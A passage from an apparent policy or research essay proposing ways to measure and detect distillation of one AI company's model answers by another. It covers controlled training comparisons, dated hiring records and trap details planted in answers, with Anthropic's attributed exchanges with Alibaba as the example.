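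A company could measure the value of copied answers by training two models from the same starting point, with the same chips and methods, and giving the answers to only one. It should also train a third on the best lawful substitute, such as answers from an open model, to compare copying with what it would otherwise have done. Testing each version with different amounts of computing would show how much the value of the answers depends on the chips, and vice versa.

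Small versions of this experiment need little computing power. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on different teachers' answers, using identical settings and two chips per run. It tested whether researchers can tell which teacher a student learned from. But results from models this small may not hold for the largest ones.

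For algorithmic insights, investigators would need dated records. If a company's records showed that it began using an unusual method a week after hiring an engineer who knew it, and that it had never tried anything similar, the method probably came with the engineer. The company's own tests of the method would then show how much computing it saved. Without such records, two companies that use the same method may have read the same paper or had the same idea independently.

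An AI company could make copying easier to detect by slipping a harmless invented detail into its answers to suspicious accounts. Mapmakers used to draw streets that didn't exist for the same reason. If a later model repeated the detail, that would be good evidence of copying. A model calling itself Claude is weaker evidence, because it might have picked that up from the web. A repeated detail would show that some answers had been copied, but not how much they helped.

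Anthropic could start measuring how much capability the transfers add without cooperation from China. It has records of the exchanges it attributes to Alibaba, and Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models. Anthropic could train one copy of an older Qwen model on those exchanges and another on the same number of answers from an open model, then publish the difference in capability between the two.
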